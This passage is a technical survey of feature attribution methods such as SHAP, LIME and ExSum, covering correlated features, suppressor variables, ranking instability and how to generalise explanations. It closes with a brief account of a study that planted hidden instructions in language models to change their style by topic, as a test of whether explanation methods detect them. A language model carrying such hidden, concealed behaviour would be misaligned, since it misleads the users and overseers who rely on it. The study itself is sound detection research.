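By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. One can take the function that best fits the random labels and change it only in a tiny neighbourhood of the input to give it the required gradient. SHAP depends on much more of the input space, but it is also uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. A tree splits the inputs into boxes and gives one output per box. The SHAP scores at an input depend only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with that input. A deep enough tree can fit any finite set of points that share no coordinate with the input, using boxes small enough to exclude every point that does. The result holds even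 for sums of one-feature trees, because SHAP recovers each feature's exact contribution only at this one input and doesn't determine the rest of the function.

Both methods become informative once the reader knows that the model is simple. For gradients, it is enough to know that the slope is bounded and cannot change too quickly, and for SHAP, that the tree's depth is limited. Any actual tree has a finite depth, so the negative result is more about a reader who knows nothing about the tree than about the tree itself. "Informative" is also a weak standard, since any reduction in flexibility meets it. A SHAP score can meet it and still not show the direction of the response, as happened with the line and the parabola, which were both simple models with one feature.

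*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), an early reply to the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, calls the result unsurprising because nobody should expect a linear summary to capture a highly non-linear model. It proves instead that scores for single features fail on very simple functions if the features include one correlated group, and it proposes scoring groups of features together. The criticism is fair for the general theorem, which needs models with enough pieces to bend. But a straight line and a parabola are simple functions, and they are enough to make the sign ambiguous. Correlation causes further problems, including the unstable rankings that *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) studies.

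### Words that are present or absent

The theorem assumes that features vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues extend it only to discrete features with sufficiently many values. A word that is either present or absent has just two values, so it can be removed but not changed slightly. If a text had a single word and the baseline were the empty text, completeness would make the score equal to the effect of removing the word, and the reader's prediction would be exactly right.

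The problem returns with two words, because the other word supplies the "elsewhere" that the proof requires. For example, we can lower the output of the sentiment model from the previous section by 3 for each of the one-word texts.

| | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Output for the empty text | 0 | 0 |
| Output for "good" | +2 | -1 |
| Output for "not" | -0.5 | -3.5 |
| Output for "not good" | -1.5 | -1.5 |
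| Shapley value of "not" | -2.0 | -2.0 |
| Shapley value of "good" | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Change in output if "good" is removed | +1.0 | -2.0 |

The two models give the same output for "not good", and its words have the same Shapley values in both. But removing "good" raises one model's output and lowers the other's. No rule for reading Shapley values can tell the models apart, so for the claim "removing this word would raise the output", any such rule's sensitivity and specificity again sum to at most 1 over any class of models that contains both. Occlusion does distinguish them, because it measures the effect of removing the word.

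A word can also get a score of zero even though removing it would change the output. If the original model gave "not good" -2.5 instead of -1.5, adding "good" first would raise the output by 2 and adding it second would lower the output by 2. Its Shapley value would therefore be 0, but removing it from "not good" would raise the output by 2.

In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) give an example in which SHAP assigns zero to the only feature that matters for the input being explained. Their model has two on-off features. If the first is on, the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is off, the output is 3/2 with the second on and -1/2 with it off. Both features are on in the input they explain, and the baseline weights all four combinations equally. Learning that the first feature is on raises the expected output from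 3/4 to 1 if the second is unknown, but lowers it from 5/4 to 1 if the second is already known to be on. These changes cancel, so SHAP gives the first feature 0. It gives the second 0.25. But switching off the second feature alone leaves the output at 1, while switching off the first alone raises it to 3/2. They present similar examples with continuous features and outputs without jumps, so the effect doesn't depend on the on-off design.

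They propose to repair this by changing what the Shapley formula averages. Instead of using the expected output, they give a set of features the value 1 if fixing those features guarantees the prediction, and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, the first feature then scores 1 and the second 0. A score of zero now means that the feature belongs to no minimal set that guarantees the prediction, which is much closer to what people take zero to mean. But the scores are never negative, so they don't show the direction of a feature's effect. For complex models, checking the guarantee over all possible inputs takes too much computation, so the software checks it over a sample.

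Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from their scores with those from ordinary SHAP on eleven datasets and reported essentially no correlation, but the overlap varied across models and datasets. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree on a small dataset of flowers, 0.37 for a logistic regression on census data, and 0 for a neural network on handwritten digits. The rankings agreed best on some of the simplest models.

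### Changing the input and running the model

One can find out how the output would respond to a change by making the change and running the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this alternative, first defining the task concretely and then running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen for that task. For example, two runs show that raising $x$ from 0.3 to 0.4 raises the parabola's output from 0.09 to 0.16. They find that this direct approach can outperform many of the more complex attribution methods. It needn't take more computation, since SHAP also has to run the model on many altered inputs to estimate its averages.

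Claims about a whole range of values require more runs. To test "The model ignores age between 40 and 60", we need runs at many ages, and the output could still change between two of them. If we know that the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, and the runs are spaced $\delta$ apart, then the output at any value between them differs by at most $L\delta/2$ from the output at the nearest tested value. Without such a bound, the runs are evidence but don't guarantee what happens between them. The number of runs also grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Testing ten values of one feature takes ten runs, but testing all combinations of ten values for six features takes a million. Direct querying therefore suits specific questions, chosen in advance, about one or a few features.

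*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) still uses attribution, but it compares the input with one specific altered input instead of a background distribution. It divides the difference in output among the features that changed. Anyone can check the total by running the model on both inputs, but each feature's share still depends on a rule for dividing the effects of interactions.

Direct queries can also check SHAP scores. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that predicts heart disease, where a patient's predicted risk can fall with age even though the SHAP scores for age rise. In a plot of these scores against age, a 43-year-old patient has a score of -0.22, while patients of about 53 have scores near zero. A doctor would naturally conclude from the plot that the model would predict a higher risk if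 this patient were older. But when the researchers changed only the age of one patient whose neighbours' scores also rose with age, the predicted risk went down. The plot shows only the scores for age, and changing a patient's age can also change the scores of other features, such as chest pain during exercise.

The doctor's reading is correct if the model is additive, that is, if it sums separate functions of each feature. Few useful models are additive everywhere, but many may be nearly so among similar patients. Günther and colleagues prove that an additive model fits the real one well in such a region if each feature's SHAP score varies little among patients with the same value of that feature. If this remaining variance is at most $\varepsilon$ for each of $d$ features, the mean squared error is at most $d^2\varepsilon$. To check a SHAP plot, they take the 50 most similar patients, vary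 the age of each, and draw the largest and smallest changes in the prediction as two lines around the plot. The doctor can use the plot to predict how a change in age would affect the prediction where the lines are close together, but they are far apart for the patient whose predicted risk fell with age.

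## Does a high score say anything about the data or the world?

A doctor who reads the heart-disease plot correctly learns how the model's prediction responds to age, which may differ from how the patient's actual risk responds. Suppose the same model gives a high score to chest pain during exercise. A reader could take the score as support for any of three claims:

- The model's output depends on chest pain (a claim about dependence).
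- Chest pain carries information about whether a patient has heart disease (a claim about information).
- Relieving the pain would make heart disease less likely (a claim about causes).

Chest pain is a symptom, so the claims about dependence and information can be true while the causal claim is false. A painkiller could lower the predicted risk without changing the disease. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state. When features are correlated, even the claims about dependence and information can be true without each other. A model can ignore an informative feature or depend on one that is uninformative by itself.

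### Breaking or keeping the correlations

The two ways of filling in absent features for Shapley values treat correlations differently. Taking the missing values from any other inputs breaks their correlations with the known features, while taking them only from inputs that agree with the known features keeps those correlations intact. With $S$ for the known features and $\bar S$ for the others, the two choices are

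$$v_{\text{break}}(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \qquad v_{\text{keep}}(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Papers usually call the version that breaks correlations "interventional" or "marginal", and the version that keeps them "observational" or "conditional".

The model $f = x_1$ ignores $x_2$. Suppose both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their correlation is 0.8, and both equal 1 in the input we want to explain.

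| Known features | Expected output, correlations broken | Expected output, correlations kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where we know $x_2$ alone. If we keep the correlation, learning that $x_2$ is 1 raises our best guess for $x_1$ to 0.8. The score of $x_2$ is then 0.4, the average of 0.8 (if we learn it first) and 0 (if we learn it second), and $x_1$ gets the remaining 0.6. If we break the correlation, $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0.

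Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a similar example to argue for breaking the correlations. They point out that if a feature the function never uses can get credit, a non-zero score no longer shows that the function depends on that feature. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the correlations kept, and broke them only as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the right quantity and that "improving" it would be a mistake.

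Others defend keeping the correlations, including Aas and colleagues and Frye and colleagues, according to *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020). Frye and colleagues object that breaking correlations means running the model on impossible inputs, such as an adult's height combined with a toddler's weight. The model's output for such a person may be arbitrary, because its training data contained nobody like that.

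Chen and colleagues argue that whether to break or keep the correlations depends on the purpose. Breaking them is "true to the model", in that a non-zero score implies that the function depends on the feature, although a zero score doesn't rule this out, as the previous section showed. Keeping them is "true to the data", in that a non-zero score implies that knowing the feature changes the expected output, at least in combination with some of the others. If the model predicts well, a non-zero score of this second kind is also evidence about the outcome.

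Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with records of 25,535 people from a US health survey. A linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. It did not use body mass index. When they kept the correlations between features and included body mass index among the features being scored, it received credit and the other features received less. Such scores could reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its developers had left out, though Chen and colleagues add that a simple correlation analysis can do this too.

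For the model-focused purpose, they trained a model to predict which borrowers on a lending site would default. They then moved each applicant's highest-scoring features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from scores that break the correlations. This was almost certain in advance. For a linear model, such a score is

$$s_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$$

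where $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight and $\mu_i$ its average, and this is exactly how much the output falls when the feature moves to its average. The test confirms that the scores describe the model. It doesn't show that an applicant who made these changes would be more likely to repay.

For the data-focused purpose, they took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Scores that keep the correlations recovered more of the 40 genes, because they gave credit to genes the lasso had dropped. Scores that break the correlations did about as well when the model was an elastic net, which itself spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the calculation that keeps the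 correlations took six hours.

### Features that only remove noise

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, study the opposite case, where the model depends on a feature that is uninformative by itself. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) Their starting point is an example that Haufe and others published in 2014. The outcome $z$ is either -1 or 1, and there are two measurements:

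$$x_1 = z + \eta \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

Here $\eta$ is noise, independent of the outcome. A model given only $x_2$ can do no better than guess. But $x_1 - x_2$ always equals $z$, so the best model subtracts $x_2$ from $x_1$. A feature like $x_2$, which improves predictions by removing noise from another feature, is a suppressor variable.

Suppose the outcome is 1 and the noise is 2, so that $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$. With the correlations broken, $x_1$ scores 3 and $x_2$ scores -2. The suppressor, $x_2$, still gets credit if we keep the correlations. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 2, the expected output is 0.64 once we know $x_1$, and learning $x_2$ as well raises it to 1. Learning $x_2$ first doesn't change the expected output. The score for $x_2$ is the average of these two gains, 0.36 and 0, which is 0.18.

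Wilming and colleagues derive formulas for a more general version of the example and find that the gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both versions of SHAP all give the suppressor a non-zero score. Looking only at the top-ranked features wouldn't reliably exclude suppressors, because a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

A patient's age might be a suppressor. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model then uses age to determine whether a reading is unusually high for that patient.

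Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how easily someone could misread such a score. They simulate patients who eat breakfast before a blood glucose test, against their doctor's instructions:

$$\text{glucose} = 85 + 0.4 \times \text{carbohydrates} + 40 \times \text{diabetes} + \text{noise}$$

Diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest, and breakfast has no connection with it. Yet with the correlations kept, a large breakfast gets a negative Shapley value, as if it protected against diabetes, because it is another possible explanation for a high reading. Before noise, the formula gives a reading of 125 for a healthy patient who ate 100 grams of carbohydrates. After 20 grams, the expected reading is 93 for a healthy patient and 133 for a diabetic one. With the simulation's noise (a standard deviation of 10), the probability of diabetes at a reading of 125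 is about 96% after the small breakfast and less than 0.01% after the large one.

### Should a score have to track the outcome?

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) regard credit for suppressors as a symptom of a wider problem, which is that researchers design an attribution method first and only then look for questions it might answer. They propose that researchers instead start by finding out what users need to know, turn this into a formal problem, design a method for it, analyse the method mathematically, test it on data where the right answer is known, and only then improve secondary qualities such as robustness.

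They propose the statistical association property as one formal requirement. A method has this property if it gives a feature a non-zero score only when the feature and the outcome are statistically dependent. They argue that people assume this property whenever scores are used to check a model against expert knowledge, make scientific discoveries or decide what to change in the world. Common tests of faithfulness can't detect a violation. For example, removing $x_2$ from the model $x_1 - x_2$ makes its predictions worse, so a method that highlights $x_2$ passes these tests.

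One could reply that it passes for a good reason, because the model does use $x_2$. Entering 0 instead of 2 for $x_2$ raises the output from 1 to 3, and a score of zero would hide this. Haufe and colleagues grant that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, but they question what "use" means, since the model's output is statistically independent of $x_2$. If the noise increased by 1, both measurements would increase by 1 and the output would stay the same. The disagreement is therefore about which claim a score should support, and no calculation can settle it.

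Some methods do give suppressors a score of zero. One of them, Pattern, scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output, which measures how the two vary together. The table compares Pattern with Shapley values for $x_2$ in both examples, assuming the outcome in the earlier example is $x_1$ itself.

| | Model $x_1$ | Model $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Does the function depend on $x_2$? | no | yes |
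| Is $x_2$ by itself informative about the outcome? | yes | no |
| Shapley value of $x_2$, correlations broken | 0 | -2 |
| Shapley value of $x_2$, correlations kept | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| Covariance of $x_2$ with the output | 0.8 | 0 |

Here, breaking the correlations gives the right answer about dependence, and the covariance gives the right answer about information. Shapley values that keep the correlations give $x_2$ credit in both examples, so they don't show which of the two claims is true.

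Pattern was made for linear models. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, apply a similar correction to a local linear approximation such as LIME's. On a benchmark with known answers, their method assigned less importance to irrelevant features than other methods did. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) calls the effect of suppressors in practice hard to estimate and likely to differ between fields.

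The statistical association property is also too strict as a general rule. Suppose the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Each coin alone is independent of the outcome, so the property requires a score of zero for both, although together they determine the outcome. Martin and Haufe likewise argue that looking at features one at a time isn't enough.

### From the model's inputs to causes in the world

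Janzing and colleagues rule out using Shapley values with broken correlations to support causal claims about the world, though the word "interventional" can suggest this use. They treat the numbers entered into a program as causes of its output, and distinguish these numbers from the real properties they record. Changing the entry for chest pain changes the prediction whether or not anyone's pain has changed.

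People who use scores to choose an action often need the stronger claim. A loan applicant only needs to know that a higher salary would improve the model's output, since that may be enough to get the loan. But a doctor in intensive care who uses scores to choose a medication wants to improve the patient's chance of survival. Haufe and colleagues warn that the best model may rely on suppressors and on effects of the outcome, such as symptoms. Changing either would alter the prediction without helping the patient.

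Data on the features and the outcome can't generally show whether changing a feature in the world would change the outcome. In the example with $f = x_1$, the correlation of 0.8 could arise because $x_2$ causes $x_1$, because $x_1$ causes $x_2$, or because something else causes both. If the outcome depends directly only on $x_1$, changing $x_2$ would change the outcome only in the first case, but the Shapley values would be identical in all three.

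Martin and Haufe therefore bring in causal knowledge from outside the data. Their method, cc-Shapley, requires a diagram of which variables cause which. When it scores one feature, it treats the others as if someone had set their values rather than observed them. If a doctor could set a patient's glucose to 125, the reading would no longer be a clue to diabetes, and knowing about breakfast wouldn't change the estimate, so breakfast gets a score of zero. Glucose still gets credit, although in this example it is an effect of diabetes and lowering it wouldn't cure the disease. Even the corrected score therefore supports only a claim about information, and any causal claim has to come from the diagram.

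### Ranking correlated features

Correlation also affects claims that one feature matters more than another. *The Attribution Impossibility*, from May 2026, proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once if equally good models rank them differently. In this theorem, the three words have the following meanings:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's overall score for it is higher. The overall score could be the average size of the feature's SHAP values.
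- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair of features. This is unrelated to the completeness of scores that sum to a difference in output.

Suppose the outcome is $x_1 + x_2$, where the features again have a correlation of 0.8, and training might produce either of these models:

$$f = 1.1x_1 + 0.9x_2 \qquad g = 0.9x_1 + 1.1x_2$$

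They are equally accurate. Each misses the outcome by $0.1(x_1 - x_2)$ in one direction or the other, which gives a mean squared error of 0.004, while the outcome's variance is 3.6. But $x_1$ has the higher overall score in $f$, and $x_2$ has the higher one in $g$. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say $x_1$. If the ranking is stable, $x_1$ also comes first for $g$, so the ranking isn't faithful to $g$. Putting $x_2$ first would likewise make a stable ranking unfaithful to $f$.

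This argument applies to any two features that two possible models rank in opposite orders. A stronger correlation between the features allows a wider range of such models. At a correlation of 0.98, the weights could differ about three times as much for the same error. The paper includes a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The central theorem assumes only that models with opposite rankings exist, which has to be tested empirically for each dataset.

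The paper surveys 77 public datasets to see how common the problem is. For each dataset, it compares 20 models that differ only in the random seed used in training. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features changed order in more than 10% of the models. One such pair is enough for a dataset to count, so the 68% doesn't measure how often the most important feature changed. In a well-known breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour cell size with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48%, so their order was close to random. Some of the instability in that dataset came from using different test data for each model. When all the models used the same test data, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102, out of 435.

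Correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. In a set of loan records, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age contributed about three times as much. The theorem also doesn't apply to a ranking that describes only one trained model. It limits what we can infer from one model about the data or about other models trained on the same data, whereas the result of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns what we can infer from scores about a single model's behaviour.

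The paper's remedy is to average the scores over at least 25 retrained models and to give up completeness by reporting a tie where the order remains uncertain. The averages can converge slowly. For the two measures of cell size, averages over 25 models still had a flip rate of 30%.

For published rankings, it recommends naming the correlated features, warning that their order is unstable across training runs, and giving the estimated flip rate. The suggested wording calls these features "interchangeable contributors" and adds that the ranking between groups is stable, if tests support this. Authors can also report the group's total score. "Interchangeable" is justified here as a statement about prediction. Two features may predict default equally well even though only one affects whether a borrower can repay.

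## How many explanations does a general claim about a model need?

An attribution method explains one input at a time, but a claim such as "the model recognises positive words" covers every sentence anyone might give the model. Zhou and colleagues compare such claims with claims about accuracy. Nobody should call a sentiment classifier accurate after one correct answer, since a coin toss would be right half the time. Researchers run the model on a test set and report, for example, that it is correct on 97.6% of positive reviews. They had no comparable statistic for claims about how a model uses words, and they generalised informally from a few heat maps.

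Most practical uses of attribution need a general claim about the model. If a hospital's watermark gets a high score on one X-ray, developers of a model for diagnosing COVID-19 want to know whether the model relies on the watermark wherever one appears. A near-zero score for one applicant's gender doesn't show that a loan model treats men and women alike.

People overgeneralise even from accurate explanations of simple models. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people explanations of a logistic regression or a decision tree and asked them to judge statements about what the explanations revealed. Participants understood feature importance better than most other kinds of explanation, but they were also more likely to infer things from it that it did not show. Those who made such inferences were more confident than those who recognised its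 limits.

### Turning a claim into a rule

Zhou and colleagues' method, ExSum (short for "explanation summary"), generalises the scores before interpreting them. An ExSum rule consists of a condition that selects words and a range in which their scores should fall. In the film review, "memorable" had a SHAP score of 0.48, on a scale where the largest score in the test set has size 1. The dataset also includes a sentiment rating for each word. The hasty generalisation then becomes the rule that words rated more positive than "memorable" have scores between 0.48 and 1.

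Three measures describe the quality of a rule. Let $A$ be the set of words it covers, $R$ its range, and $s(u)$ the score of a word $u$ drawn at random from a random sentence. For a rule with a single fixed range,

$$\text{coverage} = P(u \in A)$$

$$\text{validity} = P\bigl(s(u) \in R \mid u \in A\bigr)$$

$$\text{sharpness} = 1 - P\bigl(s(u) \in R\bigr)$$

Coverage is the share of all words that the rule applies to, and validity is the share of those words whose scores fall in the range the rule predicts. Sharpness measures how specific that range is. It is high if few words overall have scores in the range, and zero if all do.

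The "memorable" rule covers 1.6% of words and has a sharpness of 99.8%, but its validity is only 3.1% because very positive words almost never score as high as "memorable" did in that review. To be right 90% of the time, the rule needs a range from -0.01 to 1, which lowers its sharpness to 28.6%. This wider range supports only the claim that very positive words seldom have clearly negative scores. The second generalisation from the review, that the model ignores stop words, holds more often, but only 64% of stop words have scores within 0.05 of zero.

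Validity means little without sharpness. With a sharpness of 28.6%, the range from -0.01 to 1 contains the scores of 71.4% of all words, so a rule that applied it to words picked at random would already be right 71.4% of the time. Restricting it to very positive words raises this to 90.4%, a gain of 19 percentage points. In general, the gain over chance is

$$\text{validity} - (1 - \text{sharpness}) = \text{validity} + \text{sharpness} - 1$$

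The original "memorable" rule gains only 2.9 points, despite its high sharpness. A rule that allowed every possible score would have 100% validity but gain nothing.

### One, ten or thirty examples

To evaluate informal practice, Zhou and colleagues simulated a person who inspects 1, 10 or 30 explained sentences and then generalises in one of three ways:

- A belief-guided person starts with an expectation, such as that stop words score within 0.05 of zero, and adjusts it to the examples.
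- A person who fits quantiles has no expectation and takes the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the observed scores.
- A person who goes word by word makes a separate rule for each word in the examples, with a margin of 0.03 on either side of its observed scores.

The table gives the average results for randomly chosen sentences, measured on other sentences.

| Way of generalising | Validity, 1 example | Validity, 10 examples | Validity, 30 examples | Sharpness, 30 examples |
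|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-guided, positive words | 63% | 71% | 66% | 56% |
| Belief-guided, stop words | 58% | 56% | 57% | 55% |
| Quantiles, positive words | 45% | 75% | 82% | 26% |
| Quantiles, stop words | 73% | 84% | 86% | 24% |
| Word by word | 41% | 68% | 78% | 39% |

The person guided by an initial belief did hardly better with thirty examples than with one, because the belief was wrong and continued to shape the rule. Fitting quantiles became more reliable with more examples, but largely because the ranges grew wider. For positive words, sharpness fell from 56% with one example to 26% with thirty. Making rules word by word produced over 500 rules from thirty examples. Similar words got very different ranges, and about half the words in the test sentences still had no rule. These rules were always right about the sentences they came from, so their errors could be found only by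 testing them on new sentences.

Zhou and colleagues also tried choosing examples with submodular pick, a procedure from the original LIME paper that selects a diverse set. This brought in more distinct words, but validity was generally lower because common words were under-represented.

If someone fixes a rule before looking at any examples, probability theory gives a minimum number of examples needed to test it. The claim about stop words is true of 64% of cases, so three stop words drawn at random would all agree with it 26% of the time, and ten would do so about 1% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that a rule is right at least 90% of the time takes 29 randomly drawn cases with no exceptions, since $0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$. Each exception raises the number needed. If a rule covers only 1.6% of words, finding 29 cases takes about 90 sentences of 20 words each. If the examples helped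 to set the rule's range, testing it requires new ones.

### Nine rules for a sentiment classifier

Zhou and colleagues then built a fuller summary of the same classifier from 300 sentences and tested it on another 1,910. The summary has nine rules in order of priority, so a word covered by two rules falls under the higher one. They aimed for a validity of about 90% and made each range as sharp as that allowed. The last column of the table gives the gain over chance, calculated with the formula above.

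| Rule for | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness | Gain over chance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly negative adjectives | 3.2% | 91.6% | 83.5% | 75.1 |
| Other strongly negative words | 1.2% | 89.9% | 71.4% | 61.3 |
| Negation | 1.2% | 89.5% | 65.1% | 54.6 |
| Strongly positive words | 5.1% | 91.9% | 40.0% | 31.9 |
| Weakly negative words | 5.7% | 91.7% | 31.4% | 23.1 |
| Names of people | 2.4% | 90.9% | 28.4% | 19.3 |
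| Stop words | 47.5% | 90.8% | 23.5% | 14.3 |
| Words with no sentiment | 17.1% | 90.0% | 15.6% | 5.6 |
| Weakly positive words | 15.4% | 91.2% | 11.3% | 2.5 |

On the held-out sentences, the nine rules together cover every word, with a validity of 89.4% and a sharpness of 26.2%. A random guess would reach a validity of about 75%. Zhou and colleagues describe the result as a crude understanding that misses many subtleties. The rules are informative about strongly negative words and negation, which are rare. The last three rows make up 80% of the text, and the rules there do little better than chance.

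Strongly positive words have a score range from 0.01 to 1, so their scores are usually positive but could be almost any size. For weakly positive words, the range extends down to -0.11. Stop words have an average range from -0.07 to 0.12, so "the" or "of" can sometimes score higher than a strongly positive word. Zhou and colleagues attribute the tilt towards positive scores to the way SHAP masks words, since masking stop words leaves ungrammatical fragments that the classifier rates as more negative. A reader who saw only the score of -0.02 for "for" would have no reason to suspect this tilt.

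Their second experiment used LIME scores for a BERT model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. A word that appears in both questions should have a similar score in each. The two scores were within 0.07 of each other about 90% of the time when the model judged the questions to be different, but the margin had to be 0.18 to cover the same share of cases when it judged them to be the same. Words without a match scored between -0.35 and 0.01 in pairs judged different, so they mostly pushed the model towards "different", as they should. For pairs judged the same, no range for these words reached both 90% validity and 10% sharpness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that "different" may be the model's default answer, which changes little when words are removed, whereas "same" depends on all parts of both questions.

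Eleven rules for this model had a validity of 90.0% and a sharpness of 29.1% on about 40,000 held-out examples. An automatic alternative, which used one range for each word, needed over 2,000 rules. At almost the same sharpness, it covered only 82.3% of the words and had a validity of 84.4%. It probably did worse because a word's score here depends heavily on whether the other question contains a match.

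Each set of rules took about three hours of manual work, even with software that tuned the ranges. The results also depend on which properties of words the researchers think to use, such as sentiment ratings or matches. If they overlook an important property, the rules will miss patterns that depend on it. The two classifiers date from 2018 and 2019, so their figures are weak evidence about current language models. ExSum also summarises scores, so researchers must still take the interpretation step even when a rule is perfectly valid.

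### Averaging scores into a ranking

The usual way to generalise from many explanations is to average them. The SHAP software averages the absolute values of each feature's scores over the training data and ranks the features by that average. For *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten developers who use interpretability tools. All ten used such rankings, although they knew averages could mislead.

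An average doesn't distinguish a feature that matters a little everywhere from one that matters a lot in a few cases. Okeson and colleagues show this with a model that uses US census data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. Capital gain has the third-highest average absolute score, 0.73, compared with 0.43 for hours worked per week. But capital gain is among the three highest-scoring features for just 20% of people, and hours worked for 34%. Capital loss ranks eighth by average but second by the range between its highest and lowest scores, because of a few extreme cases.

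They then showed seven of the developers four rankings of the same features: by average, by full range, by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles, and by how often a feature is in the top three. Disagreements between the rankings gave the developers places to look for problems. One developer who explored the ranking by top-three frequency found patients with a recorded diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is unrealistically low. The developers also became less certain of what the model had learned, as the researchers had hoped. Plots of every individual score, available from the start, had not had this effect. Several developers doubted that they would have time to compare rankings in their own work. The study was small, and everyone saw the standard ranking first.

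Averaging absolute values also discards the direction of each feature's effect, and there may be no overall direction to report. Take a model with two independent features, each spread evenly between -1 and 1:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1^2 + 0.5x_2$$

The average absolute SHAP score is 0.51 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ ranks first. But raising $x_1$ lowers the output when $x_1$ is negative and raises it when $x_1$ is positive. The best linear fit to $f$ gives $x_1$ a weight of zero.

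In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove the general point with a similar function and propose reporting more than a rank. They select the top features by SHAP, fit a linear model to the black-box model's outputs, and list each feature's weight with a confidence interval. They also report how much of the variation in the outputs the linear model captures and how stable the weights are when the data are resampled. In the example, the linear model would capture only 19% of the variation, too little to rely on its weights. The confidence intervals don't account for SHAP having chosen the features. The method is for numerical predictions from tables, not for text.

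Even an average of exactly zero doesn't show that a model ignores a feature. On a single input, positive and negative contributions can cancel, as an earlier section showed. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this can happen on every input in the data. The paper uses data arranged in a ring, but a smaller example works. Suppose $x_1$ can be A, B or C and $x_2$ can be on or off, and only three combinations occur, equally often.

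| | $x_2$ off | $x_2$ on |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ = A | 1 | -5 (never occurs) |
| $x_1$ = B | -1 | 5 (never occurs) |
| $x_1$ = C | 0 (never occurs) | 0 |

The average output is 0. For the input where $x_1$ is A and $x_2$ is off, learning that $x_1$ is A changes the expected output from 0 to -1 if $x_2$ is unknown, because SHAP fills in "on" for $x_2$ a third of the time. If we already know that $x_2$ is off, this changes the expected output from 0 to 1. The score of $x_1$ is the average of these two changes, which is 0. The score is also 0 for the other two real inputs, even though the model outputs 1 for A and -1 for B when $x_2$ is off.

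Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing and averaging the scores. This adds the combinations that never occurred, and the average absolute score of $x_1$ in the example rises from 0 to 0.67. They prove that a small average over the shuffled data does justify dropping a feature, and that this also holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular way of approximating SHAP. A large average is less informative because it can come entirely from inputs that never occur, as the 0.67 does in the example.

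### Building summaries automatically

Newer methods replace the manual work in ExSum with a search. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) starts from hundreds of local explanations, each a simple model that imitates the black box near one input. Each simple model can also make predictions for other inputs, so it can be tested on the rest of the data. Coverage is the share of inputs for which at least one selected explanation comes within a chosen error of the black box's output. One version of the algorithm repeatedly adds the explanation that raises coverage most, which guarantees at least 63% of the best coverage possible with that number of explanations.

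For many of their problems, as few as five explanations were enough to imitate the model well. The algorithm chose these five from a large set after comparing them with the model's outputs across the data, so five heat maps picked at random wouldn't be enough. The measure also uses whichever of the five fits each input best, and you can't find that one without knowing the model's output.

Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, tests automatically generated rules on language models with known habits. Hidden instructions made five GPT and Llama models, all from 2024 or earlier, change their style depending on the topic. In the simplest case, a model explained very common topics in several paragraphs and all others in one sentence. Each model rated thousands of topics on 11 scales, such as how common or positive they were, and software measured properties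 of its answers, such as length and readability. Sovrano's method, RuleSHAP, uses averaged SHAP scores to decide which ratings to try most often when searching for rules that link topics to answers. These rules describe what the model writes, whereas ExSum's rules describe scores.

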